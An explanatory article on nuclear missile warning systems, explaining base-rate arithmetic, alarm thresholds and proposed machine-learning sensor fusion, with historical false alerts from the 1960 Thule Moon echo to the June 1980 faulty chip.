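# Rare-event warning systems, base rates and AI sensor fusion

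## How a warning system turns sensor readings into an alarm

A warning system uses instruments, computers and people to watch for a dangerous event and alert someone in time to act. Seismic networks are used to warn of earthquakes, and weather radars to warn of tornadoes. Some warning systems watch for events that almost never happen. The United States has used radar to watch for a nuclear missile attack since around 1960. No attack has come, so every indication of one has been wrong, but the officers on duty still have to treat the next indication as possibly real.

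The traditional way to make such an alarm easier to believe is to add a second sensor and check whether its readings match. A newer proposal is to feed all the sensors' readings into one machine-learning model that produces a single assessment. Judging either approach requires knowing how a reading becomes an alarm. *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (Hart and Goldwater, 1980) gives a good public description of this process for missile warning. Hart and Goldwater wrote it for their colleagues on the Senate Armed Services Committee after a faulty circuit twice put phantom missiles on command post screens in June 1980.

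### From a burning motor to a command post

Any warning system follows much the same steps. A sensor registers some trace of a physical event, such as a motor burning or a fault in the Earth's crust slipping. Signal processing filters out noise and turns the raw reading into a measurement, such as the position and brightness of a hot spot. Computers combine measurements from different sensors and compare the result with a threshold, the level above which the system issues an alert. People then assess the alert, and somebody decides how to respond.

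In missile warning, infrared satellites detect the heat of a burning rocket motor, and the system compares its signature (roughly, how the heat looks to the sensor) with signatures from earlier Soviet launches. This has to happen quickly because the motor burns for only four to seven minutes, according to *The U.S. Nuclear Launch Decision Process* (Blair, 2019). After that there is no hot plume to detect, so radars on the ground take over, sending out radio waves and tracking the object that reflects them.

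Which radar detects a missile first depends on where the missile was launched. Hart and Goldwater expected an attack from both submarines and Soviet territory to appear first on the satellites. Within minutes, the Pave Paws radars, which face the Atlantic and the Pacific, would detect the missiles from submarines. Several minutes later, the Ballistic Missile Early Warning System, a set of radars in Greenland, Alaska and Britain, would detect the intercontinental missiles from Soviet territory. A radar in North Dakota would detect those same missiles near the end of their flight. A real attack should therefore produce readings in a predictable order, which operators can compare with what they see on their screens.

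The radars came first. Alone they gave about fifteen minutes' notice, according to the National Security Archive, a research group that publishes declassified documents, and warning became more robust when the satellites arrived in the early 1970s. Albon (2026) reported in *Space Force Sunsets Last 1970s-Era Missile Warning Satellites* that the US Space Force has retired the last two satellites of that generation. Their successors work on the same principle. In *Analysis of USSTRATCOM Strategic Instruction 534-16*, Hayes (2026) examined a 2011 rulebook of US Strategic Command, which is in charge of nuclear forces, and found the same pairing of infrared satellites with ground radars. The rulebook's details may be out of date.

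*Dual phenomenology* is the military term for requiring that two types of sensor, relying on different physical effects, both indicate an attack. For example, a satellite detects the heat of a missile's motor, and a radar then tracks a solid object on a matching path. Two infrared satellites viewing the same plume from different angles would locate it more accurately, but they would not meet the requirement, since both detect heat.

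In 1980 the readings went to four command posts: NORAD, the joint US and Canadian command inside Cheyenne Mountain in Colorado; Strategic Air Command in Nebraska, which ran the bombers and land-based missiles; the National Military Command Center in the Pentagon; and its alternate in Maryland. The satellites and Pave Paws sent their data straight to all four. Every other sensor reported only to NORAD, whose computers analysed the data and passed on the results. An officer in Nebraska could therefore compare two displays of a submarine attack, one showing the sensors' own data and the other NORAD's analysis. This check was weaker for missiles from Soviet silos, because most of the radar evidence reached the other posts only through NORAD.

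*Sensor fusion* means combining readings from several sensors into one estimate or verdict. For example, a computer can merge a satellite's launch point with a radar's track to predict where a warhead will land. In 1980, computers did some of this work using rules that engineers had written, and officers did the rest by comparing screens and talking to each other.

### The three conferences

When data looked threatening or merely ambiguous, the command posts opened a conference call under a formal procedure. Hart and Goldwater described three levels of these calls.

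A *missile display conference* brought together the duty officers at the command posts to evaluate what a sensor had picked up. It ended when the commander of NORAD judged that the data showed either a threat to North America or the absence of one. If the commander thought a threat possible, the next step was a *threat assessment conference*. This added more senior people, such as the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, and it could order first steps to help forces survive, for instance preparing an airborne command post for take-off. If the threat persisted, a *missile attack conference* would bring in all the senior leaders, including the president. Nobody had ever convened one by 1980, and Barrett, Baum and Hostetler (2013), in *Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War*, knew of no American case since. (The 2011 rulebook has other names, "National Event" and "National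 Threat" conferences.)

Barrett and colleagues, who modelled accidental nuclear war mathematically, gave a tidier account of how an alarm escalates. An indication from one sensor system starts a missile display conference, and corroboration by a second system starts a threat assessment conference. NORAD then reports low or high confidence. In normal times, high confidence requires confirmation from more than one radar system. The alarm reaches the president only if NORAD reports high confidence.

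In practice, the procedure was looser than this. Of the four threat assessment conferences that Hart and Goldwater listed for 1979 and 1980, two resulted from computer errors, with no sensor detecting anything. Barrett and colleagues, drawing on earlier research by Blair, also wrote that during high tension one type of sensor would be enough for a high-confidence report. There is some logic to this, since an attack is more likely in a crisis and the same reading therefore deserves more weight. But it removes the second check when a mistake would be most dangerous.

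NORAD judged whether missiles were coming, while the president and the commands that held the weapons handled the response. Hart and Goldwater asked officials whether the two jobs should be merged and found nobody in favour, though they noted that hardly anyone had formally studied the question.

### How much time there is

An intercontinental missile takes about 30 minutes to arrive. Blair divided up those minutes for a Russian attack as follows.

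| Minutes after launch | What happens |
|---|---|
| 1 | A satellite detects the hot plume |
| 4 | Warning teams report their first confidence level: none, medium or high |
| 4 to 9 | If confidence is medium or high, officers notify the president and call advisers |
| 9 to 10 | The head of Strategic Command briefs the president on the threat and the options |
| 10 to 15 | Ground radars detect the missiles in mid-flight |
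| 10 to 17 | The president deliberates |
| 17 to 22 | The president gives an order, and missile crews receive and authenticate it |
| 22 to 27 | US land-based missiles leave their silos |
| 27 to 30 | The first Russian warheads detonate |

On this schedule, the satellites' detection alone prompts the president's briefing, which begins before the radars report. *Defensive Watch* (1985), an Air Force officer's article in Air & Space Forces Magazine, assured readers that no significant action occurs until a second source verifies the satellites' detection, unless one source provides early and substantial evidence. Both accounts can be right if "significant action" means launching weapons.

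Estimates of the president's share of the half hour vary. Blair's schedule allows seven minutes. Analysts cited in the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2024) put it at less than ten minutes, and NTI, a nonprofit that works on nuclear risks, puts it at two or three minutes at best. The estimates probably differ because they allow different amounts of time for the steps before and after.

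Missiles from submarines leave less time. Hart and Goldwater wrote that their flight could be short, without giving a figure, and that they could destroy many of the radars and command posts. Gronlund and Wright (1992), in *Depressed trajectory SLBMs*, calculated that a submarine's missiles fired on a flattened path can arrive in about the time bombers need to escape or land-based missiles need to launch. Postol (2022) estimated that radar would give Russian leaders seven to eight minutes' warning of missiles from American submarines. In the model of Barrett and colleagues, leaders can have effectively no time left to decide once the warning system has confirmed a submarine launch. Any scheme that improves an alarm by waiting for more evidence has to work within these limits.

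### Why the threshold is low

Four terms describe how well an alarm performs, and an invented household smoke alarm can illustrate them all.

- The *base rate* is how often the event really occurs, before anyone considers an alarm. If the house catches fire once in 200 years, the base rate is 0.005 fires a year.
- The *hit rate* is the share of real events for which the system raises an alarm. If the alarm sounds in 95 of every 100 fires, the hit rate is 95 percent.
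- The *false-alarm rate* is the share of event-free observations that raise an alarm. If burnt toast sets the alarm off on two of the year's 365 fire-free days, the false-alarm rate is about half a percent per day, or two false alarms per year.
- *Alarm credibility* is the probability that the event is real given that the alarm has sounded. In this house it is about one in 400, since some 400 false alarms go by for each fire.

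The base rate depends on what one counts as the event. *The Big Hole in NORAD*, published in Air & Space Forces Magazine, reports that the missile warning center received data on up to 600 real launches a year late in the Cold War. The satellites therefore detected launches routinely, but none of those launches was an attack on North America.

Setting the threshold involves a trade-off between the hit rate and the false-alarm rate. A lower threshold lets the system catch fainter or stranger launches, but it also picks up more of the many things that are not launches. The retired satellites' sensors could detect forest fires and volcanic eruptions, as Albon noted, and the 2011 rulebook mentions aurora and solar glare as background noise. Hart and Goldwater called the balance a continuing problem because the satellites had to be sensitive enough to miss no launch without swamping the command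 posts with irrelevant detections. The military leaned towards sensitivity, and thousands of display conferences followed.

A false detection at this stage takes up some of the duty officers' time, whereas a missed launch could mean losing the command posts and the bombers on the ground. Hayes recounts that commanders of forces overseas, who face short-range missiles, have openly adopted a policy of putting speed first and accepting more false reports. An operator there who releases a false report sends a cancellation message, but failing to report a real launch is officially called "mission failure".

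Further along the chain, a false alarm becomes the worse error, because one that reaches the president could start a nuclear war. The system therefore has several thresholds, with a low one for the sensor and a higher one at each conference. The 2011 rulebook requires warning of an attack on the United States to be "unambiguous", even though some of the same satellites serve both kinds of warning. Hayes thinks that requirement is often misleading, if not delusional, since real information usually arrives degraded. The rulebook itself acknowledges that operators can adjust the rate of false reports but never eliminate them. *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981), a report by GAO, the auditors who work for Congress, similarly concluded that nobody can build a system to cover every exception.

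Moving the threshold reduces one kind of mistake only by increasing the other. To reduce both, a system needs better evidence or better use of the evidence it has. This is the appeal of *learned fusion*, in which a model learns from data how to combine sensor readings instead of using a rule written by engineers. For example, a neural network could train on thousands of past launches and false detections, then turn each new set of satellite and radar readings into one score.

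*Pentagon looks to AI to identify space and missile threats* (Peck, 2026) describes a Pentagon call for bids, due that September, for software that fuses video, satellite imagery, radar and classified intelligence reports into "confidence-scored alerts". The alerts could go to human analysts or straight into automated systems. The call specifies a maximum delay of five seconds, and preferably two, but for accuracy it specifies only a "significant" improvement over existing systems.

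A score of 97 percent on an attack alert may not measure how credible the alarm is, although an officer will naturally read it that way. The model behind the score will have been trained on test launches, space launches and simulations, because there has never been a real attack to learn from. More sensors can provide evidence that a single satellite lacks, and a model may well weigh that evidence better than tired people on a conference call. But the model may also turn the same thin evidence into a higher score without making the alarm any more credible.

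## Why most alarms for very rare events are false

How far an alarm can be trusted depends on how good the detector is and how often the event happens. When the event almost never happens, even an excellent detector raises mostly false alarms. *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 2000) illustrates this with a medical test that gives the right answer for 99 percent of sick people and 99 percent of healthy people. One person in 10,000 has the disease. If a million people take the test, 99 of the 100 sick people test positive, but so do 9,999 of the 999,900 healthy people. Someone who tests positive has only about a 1 percent chance of being sick, which often surprises people. Going by the accuracy of the test and forgetting how rare the disease is is usually called the *base-rate fallacy*.

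### Bayes' rule for alarms

Bayes' rule gives the general calculation, which is simplest in odds. Odds compare the chance that something is true with the chance that it isn't, so a chance of 1 in 10,000 means odds of 1 to 9,999.

An alarm can sound in two situations. Either the event is happening and the system catches it, which has a probability of the base rate times the hit rate, or nothing is happening and the system errs, which has a probability of one minus the base rate, times the false-alarm rate. Dividing one probability by the other gives the odds that the event is real:

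odds after the alarm = odds before the alarm × (hit rate ÷ false-alarm rate)

The fraction in brackets is the alarm's *likelihood ratio*, or how many times more probable the alarm is if the event is real than if it is not. For the medical test it is 0.99 divided by 0.01, or 99. Multiplying odds of 1 to 9,999 by 99 gives odds of 1 to 101, or about 1 percent, as before.

The formula also shows that cutting the false-alarm rate can improve the odds that an alarm is true much more than raising the hit rate can. Raising the hit rate from 70 percent to the maximum of 100 percent improves those odds by less than half. Each tenfold cut in the false-alarm rate improves them tenfold, and in principle the rate can keep falling. If an event is present in one in a million observations, the false-alarm rate must be below one in a million for an alarm to be more likely true than false.

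Axelsson pointed out that when events are rare, the absence of an alarm nearly guarantees that nothing is wrong. This is true whatever the detector's quality, because we could be nearly certain that nothing was wrong even without a detector.

### The same calculation with real counts

It is hard to apply this formula directly to missile warning, because nobody can say how many event-free observations the system makes. One could count every sweep of a satellite's sensor, or every minute, or every day. Yearly counts avoid the problem:

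alarm credibility = true alarms per year ÷ (true alarms per year + false alarms per year)

Hart and Goldwater reported that in 1979 the command posts held 1,544 routine missile display conferences, which dealt with things other than threatening or ambiguous launches. Although there was no attack that year, they held another 78 to evaluate detections that might have threatened North America, and two threat assessment conferences.

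Suppose that the chance of a missile attack is 1 in 1,000 per year and that any real attack would trigger both kinds of conference. Conferences on a possible threat would then average 0.001 true alarms a year against 78 false ones, so about 1 in 78,000 would be real. Threat assessment conferences, with two false alarms a year, would be real about 1 time in 2,000, which is a 39-fold improvement in the odds. The officers on the call therefore act as a fairly good detector, but a threat assessment conference is still almost certainly a false alarm.

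The counts are the only data in this calculation. The perfect hit rate and the annual chance of 1 in 1,000 are assumptions. The first makes the system look slightly better than it is, and the historical record provides little support for the second. An annual chance of 1 in 1,000 would make the 66 years without an attack since 1960 about 94 percent likely, but a chance of 1 in 100 would still make them about 52 percent likely. In a chapter on estimating nuclear risk, Hellman put the chance that deterrence fails at around 1 percent a year. That estimate covers more than a sudden missile attack, but even if we used it here, only about 1 in 200 threat assessment conferences would be responding to a real attack.

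The number of false alarms also varies by year. *The Probability of Accidental Nuclear War* (Marsh, 1985), a master's thesis at the Naval Postgraduate School, reproduces NORAD's figures for 1977 to 1983, which show six threat assessment conferences, two each in 1978, 1979 and 1980. At that average rate, about 1 in 860 threat assessments would be real. Conferences on possible threats rose from 43 in 1977 to 255 in 1983. Marsh attributed the rise to more sensitive sensors, more Soviet missile tests and new criteria for calling a conference, none of which made an attack more likely.

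The counts also leave out faults in which a computer or piece of communications equipment sent out false information. NORAD told Hart and Goldwater that this might happen two or three times a year, but nobody had kept records of it before June 1980. *Nuclear weapons, AI and the June 1980 US false alarms* (2023) notes that such faults would not normally lead to a display conference. They could still cause a more serious alarm, and one of the two threat assessments in 1979 began with simulated data in NORAD's computer. The 39-fold improvement is only a rough figure because some false alarms at the higher level did not come up through the lower one.

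A much larger number often appears in discussions of accidental nuclear war. *Let's go No-LOW*, citing a 1986 publication of the Center for Defense Information, reports that early warning systems generated 20,784 false indications of missile attack from 1977 through 1984, more than 5 percent of them serious enough to need a second look. This number probably counts routine conferences, mostly occasions when officers discussed something they did not consider a threatening launch or when somebody had moved a sensor. The routine conferences in Marsh's figures add up to 17,796 for 1977 to 1983, and about 3,000 more for 1984, a typical number for those years, would bring the total to 20,784. The conferences on possible threats add up to 999, or 5.6 percent of the routine ones, which fits the "second look" share. The match is still an inference, because Marsh's figures stop before 1984.

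### What a crisis changes

The same calculation shows how much more weight an alarm deserves in a crisis. Suppose there is a 10 percent chance of attack over 30 days. The 10 percent is an assumption, and the 30 days is how long US forces stayed on heightened alert during the Cuban Missile Crisis, according to the *Appendix and Supplement* to Barrett, Baum and Hostetler's (2013) model of inadvertent nuclear war.

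The 1979 rate of two false threat assessments a year works out to an expected 0.16 in 30 days. With 0.1 true ones expected in the same period, an assessment has a credibility of 38 percent, up from 1 in 2,000. The sensors and the procedure are the same in both cases, and only the chance of an attack in a given 30 days has changed, from about 1 in 12,000 to 1 in 10.

The 38 percent is probably too high, because it assumes that false alarms are no more frequent in a crisis. During a crisis, forces on both sides move more, and warning officers become readier to see an attack. Barrett and colleagues, again relying on Blair, report that NORAD took the possibility of sabotage seriously enough to justify treating an unexplained sensor failure during a crisis as a sign of attack. NORAD also counted strategic intelligence as a separate source of warning. If false threat assessments became three times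 as frequent, credibility would fall to 17 percent.

A false alarm during a crisis is also quite likely. At the 1979 rate, the chance of at least one false threat assessment in 30 days is about 15 percent. In *Accidental Nuclear War*, Wallace, Crissey and Sennott (1986) assumed that both superpowers would launch on warning, without waiting for warheads to land, and concluded that a false alarm severe enough to trigger an attack would occur in about half of all lengthy crises. Much of the gap between these figures seems to come from different definitions of an alarm. According to Barrett and colleagues, that line of work treated even an unresolved display conference as dangerous in a crisis, and display conferences on possible threats were far more common than threat assessments.

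### Where to put the threshold

One way to reduce false alarms is to raise the alarm threshold, but the system may then miss more real events. *Signal detection theory*, a branch of statistics that grew out of work on radar, can quantify this trade-off.

In a simple model, the system reduces each observation to one score, such as how closely a hot spot resembles a missile plume. Scores from event-free observations form a bell curve around a low average, and scores from real events form a bell curve of the same width around a higher one. The distance between the two averages, measured in standard deviations, is called *d′* (pronounced "d-prime"). The curves overlap, so some forest fires score higher than some missiles, and no threshold separates them perfectly. A system with a d′ of 4 and a threshold halfway between the averages is a good detector by most standards, catching 97.7 percent of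 real events and raising a false alarm on 2.3 percent of event-free observations.

The halfway point is rarely the best place for the threshold, though. Let p be the chance that an event is present in any one observation. For a given score, staying silent risks a miss and sounding the alarm risks a false alarm, so the system should sound the alarm when the expected cost of silence is greater. Rearranging that condition gives a rule for the likelihood ratio of the score. The system should sound the alarm when the ratio exceeds

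(1 − p) ÷ p × (cost of a false alarm ÷ cost of a miss)

For bell curves of equal width, this corresponds to a score of d′/2 + ln(required ratio)/d′, measured from the event-free average. The table below gives examples for an event with a one-in-a-million chance per observation.

| d′ | Cost of a miss relative to a false alarm | Required likelihood ratio | Hit rate | False alarms per million event-free observations | Alarm credibility |
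|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | Equal | 1,000,000 | 7% | 0.025 | 75% |
| 4 | 1,000 times | 1,000 | 61% | 97 | 0.6% |
| 4 | 1,000,000 times | 1 | 98% | 23,000 | 0.004% |
| 6 | Equal | 1,000,000 | 76% | 0.06 | 93% |

If a false alarm is treated as being as bad as a missed missile attack, the best policy for the weaker detector is to stay silent through 93 percent of real attacks. If a miss is treated as 1,000 times worse than a false alarm, the hit rate rises to 61 percent and credibility drops to 0.6 percent, which means about 1 alarm in 160 is real. So a system can have its threshold in the right place and still produce alarms that are nearly always false. Better evidence can give a system both a high hit rate and high credibility, as the last row shows for a d′ of 6.

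These figures depend on the *tails* of the curves, the ends where very high scores lie. In the equal-cost case, the threshold is about 5.5 standard deviations above the event-free average, and there is little reason to expect real background noise to follow a bell curve that far out. If one event-free observation in a million is a reflection that looks just like a missile, credibility falls from 75 percent to about 7 percent, although the detector would perform the same in almost any ordinary test.

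### What detectors have achieved

Computer security is a better field than missile warning for studying how real detectors perform, because it has true alarms to count and missile warning has none. Axelsson's main subject was *intrusion detection*, which uses software to search a computer system's activity records for signs of a break-in.

Axelsson imagined a small site with a few dozen users, which produces a million records a day and suffers two intrusions. Each intrusion affects about ten records, so Axelsson grouped the records into 100,000 events, two of them intrusions. If the detector catches both and has a false-alarm rate of 1 in 100,000, it raises about one false alarm a day, and 66 percent of its alarms are real. If it catches only 70 percent of intrusions, 58 percent of its alarms are still real. But with a false-alarm rate of 1 in 1,000, the site gets 100 false alarms a day,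 and only about 2 percent of alarms are real even if the detector catches every intrusion. Axelsson concluded that the false-alarm rate limits such a system, and set 1 in 100,000 as the standard.

Several of the detectors that Axelsson reviewed missed that standard by a factor of 10 to 1,000. At those rates, between 1 alarm in 10 and 1 in 1,000 would have been real. Systems that flagged anything unusual did worst. Some that looked for known patterns of attack came close to the standard, but hit rates fell sharply when testers tried attacks that were new to the systems. False alarms did not rise in that test. Axelsson suspected that this was because the testers had varied the attacks but not the harmless background traffic, so the test included no harmless traffic that was new to the detectors. It seems sensible to suspect the same problem in any test of a learned detector.

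About two decades later, *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity* (Erbacher, 2022) found little improvement. Machine-learning detectors in the published research mostly had false-alarm rates of around 1 in 100, with rare exceptions near 1 in 1,000. Using traffic figures from 2011, Erbacher calculated that a detector that wrongly flags 0.37 percent of data packets on a large network would raise about 443,000 false alarms an hour. If an analyst can check 12 an hour, checking them all would take nearly 37,000 analysts per shift.

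No organisation works like that, and the calculation treats every flagged packet as a separate case for a human, though software could merge many of them. Erbacher also cites a survey in which 37 percent of security executives reported more than 10,000 alerts a month, or more than about 14 an hour. Systems in daily use must therefore filter far more heavily than the research detectors did, but it is harder to find out what they miss as a result.

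Erbacher's criticism of how researchers report their results may matter more than the staffing figures. Erbacher criticizes the use of accuracy, the share of all observations that a system classifies correctly. At Axelsson's imaginary site, a detector that never sounds would be 99.998 percent accurate. Test data also often contains a far higher share of attacks than real traffic does; one set that Erbacher mentions was 40 percent attacks. If a detector had a 90 percent hit rate and a 1 percent false-alarm rate, 98 percent of its alarms would be real on that test set, compared with about 1 in 560 at Axelsson's site. Researchers also disagree on what "false alarm rate" means. Some use it for the share of harmless events that raise an alarm, which would be 1 percent for this detector at Axelsson's site, and others for the share of alarms that are false, which would be 99.8 percent.

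Today's detectors may well be better than the ones Erbacher reviewed, but the same arithmetic applies to them. *Addressing the Pitfalls of Image-Based Structural Health Monitoring* (Plevris, 2024) makes this point about neural networks that check photographs of bridges and buildings for damage. Even a highly accurate model can mislead engineers when few of the structures it inspects are damaged.

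Collecting more data does not necessarily reduce false alarms. Pollanen (2025), in *The Probabilistic Foundations of Surveillance Failure*, considers a system that checks each person against 1,000 suspicious attributes, each of which an innocent person has a 0.5 percent chance of matching. The chance that an innocent person matches 15 attributes chosen in advance is about 3 in 10^35. But if the system flags anyone who matches any 15 of the 1,000, it will flag about 226 people in a city of a million innocents, because there are enormously many ways to choose 15 attributes from 1,000.

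Pollanen's calculation is theoretical, and it leaves out the hit rate. Raising the threshold from 15 matches to 20 would cut the expected false alerts from 226 to fewer than one, but the system would miss any real target with only 15 to 19 matches. Whether that is a good trade depends on how many attributes real targets usually match. The result is still useful to anyone combining many sensors, because it shows that an unlikely-looking set of readings is weak evidence if the system had thousands of chances to find one.

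### What a weak alarm is good for

An alarm with a 1 in 2,000 chance of being real can still be useful if there are options between ignoring it and launching missiles. A step is worth taking when the chance that the alarm is real, multiplied by the loss the step would then prevent, exceeds the chance that the alarm is false, multiplied by the loss the step would then cause. A step that would cause little loss can pass this test even when the alarm is very unlikely to be real.

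During the false alerts of June 1980, Strategic Air Command sent bomber crews to their aircraft to start the engines. At odds of 1 in 2,000 that an alert is real, this makes sense if losing the bombers on the ground would be more than 2,000 times as bad as starting the engines for nothing, which it surely would be. Hart and Goldwater called the order "a prudent step" and stressed that an attack would have required many more decisions.

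Launching missiles is different because nobody can call them back. Suppose that launching on a false alarm is ten times as bad as failing to launch during a real attack, since submarines would survive to retaliate. An alarm would then have to be at least 91 percent likely to be real to justify a launch. The 38 percent from the crisis example is far below that, and it would be too low even if the two mistakes were equally bad.

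Officials at the time made much the same distinction. According to Time, Defense Secretary Harold Brown told President Carter in a secret 1980 memo that the automated parts of the system might occasionally produce misleading indications. He added that there was no chance of "any irretrievable actions" based on ambiguous computer information. The principle is right, but "no chance" is too strong, because the assurance depended on people following the rules under extreme pressure.

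Reversible steps still carry risks. On June 3, 1980, the Pacific Command's airborne command post took off after NORAD's commander had already confirmed there was no threat, because the response was under way and nobody stopped it in time. In a crisis, the other side might notice such preparations and mistake them for the start of an attack. People may also stop paying attention to alarms that are frequent.

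A weak alarm is also a reason to look for more evidence. To turn odds of 1 to 2,000 into even odds, officers would need a second reading that is 2,000 times more probable in a real attack than in a false alarm. It would also have to be a reading that the fault behind the alarm could not produce, or the officers would be counting the same error twice.

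## What caused past false alerts and what exposed them

A false alert can start anywhere between the sensor and the person who sends out the warning. Some sensors have worked correctly but detected something harmless, such as the Moon. In other cases no sensor detected anything, and a computer or a person later in the chain created the alert. Where the error starts largely determines what can expose it. For example, checking the raw sensor data quickly exposes a computer fault but helps little when that data is itself misleading.

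### Sensors that detected something harmless

On October 5, 1960, a new missile-warning radar at Thule in Greenland picked up strong echoes from the rising Moon. According to Time's *Reaching for the Moon*, the radar's pulses had travelled 240,000 miles to the Moon and returned after 2.6 seconds. An engineer named Holmes worked out the cause at home after someone described the signals by phone.

Accounts of what the screens showed vary widely. *4-Minute Nightmare False Signal Hints Attack, Sends U.S. Bombers to Runways*, a newspaper article from a year or so later, mentions a single missile. Time, describing a television re-creation, reports more than a hundred objects. In *The Moon and Nuclear War*, Wright (2015) writes that NORAD received signs of a massive attack with a certainty of 99.9 percent.

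Accounts agree more on what looked wrong. The computers could find no launch or landing point for the objects, according to Time, and *BMEWS*, a page on a radar history site, reports that the objects' angles and speeds did not fit a missile. The length of the alarm is less certain. The same page reports that NORAD locked the doors of Cheyenne Mountain for several hours, which can't be right because the complex did not open until 1966, according to GAO.

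The radar's engineers solved the problem with a device called the Moon Gater, which changed the receiver's frequency every second and a half whenever the Moon was due to rise. An echo from the Moon takes 2.6 seconds, so by the time it arrived the receiver had moved to another frequency. An echo from a missile 3,000 miles away takes about 0.03 seconds and would nearly always arrive before the frequency changed.

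On October 3, 1979, a radar at Mount Hebo in Oregon detected what looked like a submarine-launched missile. Colonel William Odom, military assistant to President Carter's national security adviser Zbigniew Brzezinski, joined the conference call at four in the morning. In *SIOP Changes and Tactical Warning* (1979), Odom told Brzezinski that the radar had indicated "with high confidence" that the missile would land 150 nautical miles off the coast. The Pentagon duty officer should technically have brought Brzezinski and the defense secretary into a higher-level call, but held off because no second radar confirmed the track and the predicted time of impact was passing.

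Odom found it "very chilling" to hear NORAD repeating that it had high confidence in the system. The phrase probably meant that the radar was working properly, which could be true even if it was tracking something harmless. *NORAD False Events* (1980), a set of Joint Chiefs of Staff memos about two later incidents, shows NORAD reporting its confidence in the system separately from its assessment of the threat.

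Hart and Goldwater attributed the alert to a rocket body that was about to fall out of orbit. That may be right, but two days after the alert, Odom (1979) reported in *Causes of False Warning of SLBM Launch* that further investigation had made a falling Soviet object less probable. The software was supposed to distinguish such objects from missiles, and Odom thought the cause might stay uncertain indefinitely. But Odom also mentioned that a different radar had tracked a falling object with "high confidence" a few weeks earlier, so this kind of mistake could happen. The Air Force later replaced the Mount Hebo radar with a newer Pave Paws.

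Some false alerts start with real missiles whose destination is uncertain. On March 15, 1980, the Soviet Union launched four submarine missiles from near the Kuril Islands in a training exercise. Early in a flight, the computers can predict only a fan-shaped area where a missile might land. Odom (1980), in *Threat Assessment Conference Call on Missile Warning*, noted that launches from near the islands were not unusual, but one missile's fan included Alaska, Canada and the tip of Oregon, which was enough to prompt a threat assessment conference.

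The best-known Soviet case occurred on September 26, 1983. Forden explains in *False Alarms in the Nuclear Age* that the Soviet satellites watched the edge of the Earth so that a rising missile would stand out against black space. This angle was also meant to reduce false alarms from clouds and snow. But shortly after midnight, the Sun, a satellite and the American missile fields lined up in a way that maximized the sunlight reflected from high clouds, and the system indicated several launches.

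Stanislav Petrov, the officer in charge, refused to pass the alert on, reasoning that nobody starts a war with only five missiles. His idea of what an attack would look like worked because the reflections happened to resemble a handful of launches. Forden thinks that if the system had reported hundreds, the Soviet Union might have launched its own missiles by mistake. After the false alert, the Soviet Union apparently put satellites into a different orbit to get a second view of the missile fields, so that at least one satellite would always be free of glare.

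On January 25, 1995, Russian radar crews detected a research rocket that Norwegian and American scientists had launched to study the northern lights. The rocket, the largest of its kind ever launched from the site, climbed to nearly 930 miles. To the crews, it looked like an American submarine missile that could blind Russia's radars by exploding a nuclear warhead high above them. The scientists' side had given notice of the launch, but President Boris Yeltsin activated the "nuclear football", a device for consulting military advisers during an attack. Forden is fairly confident that Yeltsin's display showed no attack, because Russian satellites were watching the American missile fields around the clock and no missiles were rising from them. The rocket was also heading away from Russia.

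BioWatch, an American programme that samples city air for dangerous microbes, has also raised false alerts, because its laboratory tests look for stretches of DNA that some harmless bacteria share with their dangerous relatives. The tests had correctly detected the DNA, so repeating them would have given the same result. More specific tests and the absence of sick people showed that there had been no attack.

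### Test data on live screens

Shortly before 9 a.m. on November 9, 1979, the screens at NORAD and the other command posts showed a massive Soviet attack. The data came from a test scenario that had entered the live warning system. Because the scenario was designed to be realistic, NORAD staff could not immediately tell from the display that the attack was not real.

Sensor data exposed one false alert, as Defense Secretary Harold Brown explained to President Carter in a memo attached to Odom (1979), in *NORAD False Alarm*. NORAD's display showed more than 200 submarine-launched missiles on their way, but the radars and satellites were working normally and had detected no missiles or launches. According to Brown, officers at Strategic Air Command and the Pentagon noticed such anomalies within 60 seconds, and the conference judged the attack spurious in less than six minutes.

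Other sources make the incident sound more serious. A National Security Archive headline reports that NORAD concluded an "attack was underway" eight minutes after the warning appeared. The State Department's *TNF* (1979), a cable for briefing NATO allies, also gives Brown's figure of six minutes, but it was meant to reassure them and probably drew on the same Pentagon information.

Accounts also differ on what the forces did. At least ten fighters took off, and the president's emergency command aircraft took off without him. Brown wrote that nobody ordered increased alert measures for any US nuclear forces. Forden, however, reports that missile launch centres received a preliminary warning, and the Union of Concerned Scientists' *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing* says that bomber crews went to their planes.

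In the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012), the historian William Burr writes that software being used to test NORAD's computers somehow passed into the regular display. He calls the usual explanation, that someone loaded the wrong tape, a distortion. After a four-month investigation, NORAD's commander, Hartinger (1980), reported that nobody could replicate the exact failure and that the cause might be human error, computer error or both.

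NORAD had asked for a separate test computer before the incident but was refused for lack of funds. Afterwards it got a separate test facility, which cost $16 million, according to GAO. In the meantime, Brown assured Carter that a new rule against connecting the test computer without warning had made a recurrence impossible.

Test data entered the live system as real twice more within four months. On March 5, 1980, during a test of a new radar site, a computer matched a simulated target to a real one. The next day, an operator in Australia put a switch in the wrong position. The Joint Chiefs' papers show that a general was monitoring each test. Staff caught both errors immediately. For the March 6 test, they had given all users 72 hours' notice and kept a voice line open. The precautions made the error easy to recognize but did not prevent it.

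In June 1978, a computer error at the radar in North Dakota led to a seven-minute threat assessment conference. Odom (1978), in *Daily Report Item*, noted that an attack had seemed very unlikely from the start because this radar comes near the end of the warning sequence.

### The faulty chip of June 1980

NORAD constantly sent messages to the other command posts to check that the lines were working. These had the same format as a real attack warning, with zeros where the number of missiles would go. In late May 1980, a chip in the device that prepared the messages began randomly replacing some of the zeros with 2s, so different posts received different numbers.

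NORAD's own screen got its data by another route and never showed the false numbers. NORAD also had no display of the data it was sending out, so its staff learned of the false alert when Strategic Air Command called to ask about it.

The first incident, on May 28, lasted six seconds. Strategic Air Command's display showed 2,020 missiles, but the officers recognized an anomaly and took no action. The second, early on June 3, lasted much longer. The timeline below follows Brown's memo to Carter in the Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980), with some details from Hart and Goldwater.

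| Minutes after the first false display | What happened on June 3 |
|---|---|
| 0 | Strategic Air Command's screen shows two missiles from submarines, and soon 200 |
| Under 2 | Strategic Air Command sends bomber crews to their aircraft to start engines |
| 6 | Its screen shows 2,020 intercontinental missiles |
| 12 | The Pentagon's screen shows 200 missiles, and the duty officer opens a missile display conference |
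| Shortly afterwards | The Pentagon's screen shows 220 intercontinental missiles that have all supposedly landed already, and the duty officer moves up to a threat assessment conference |
| 32 | The threat assessment conference ends |
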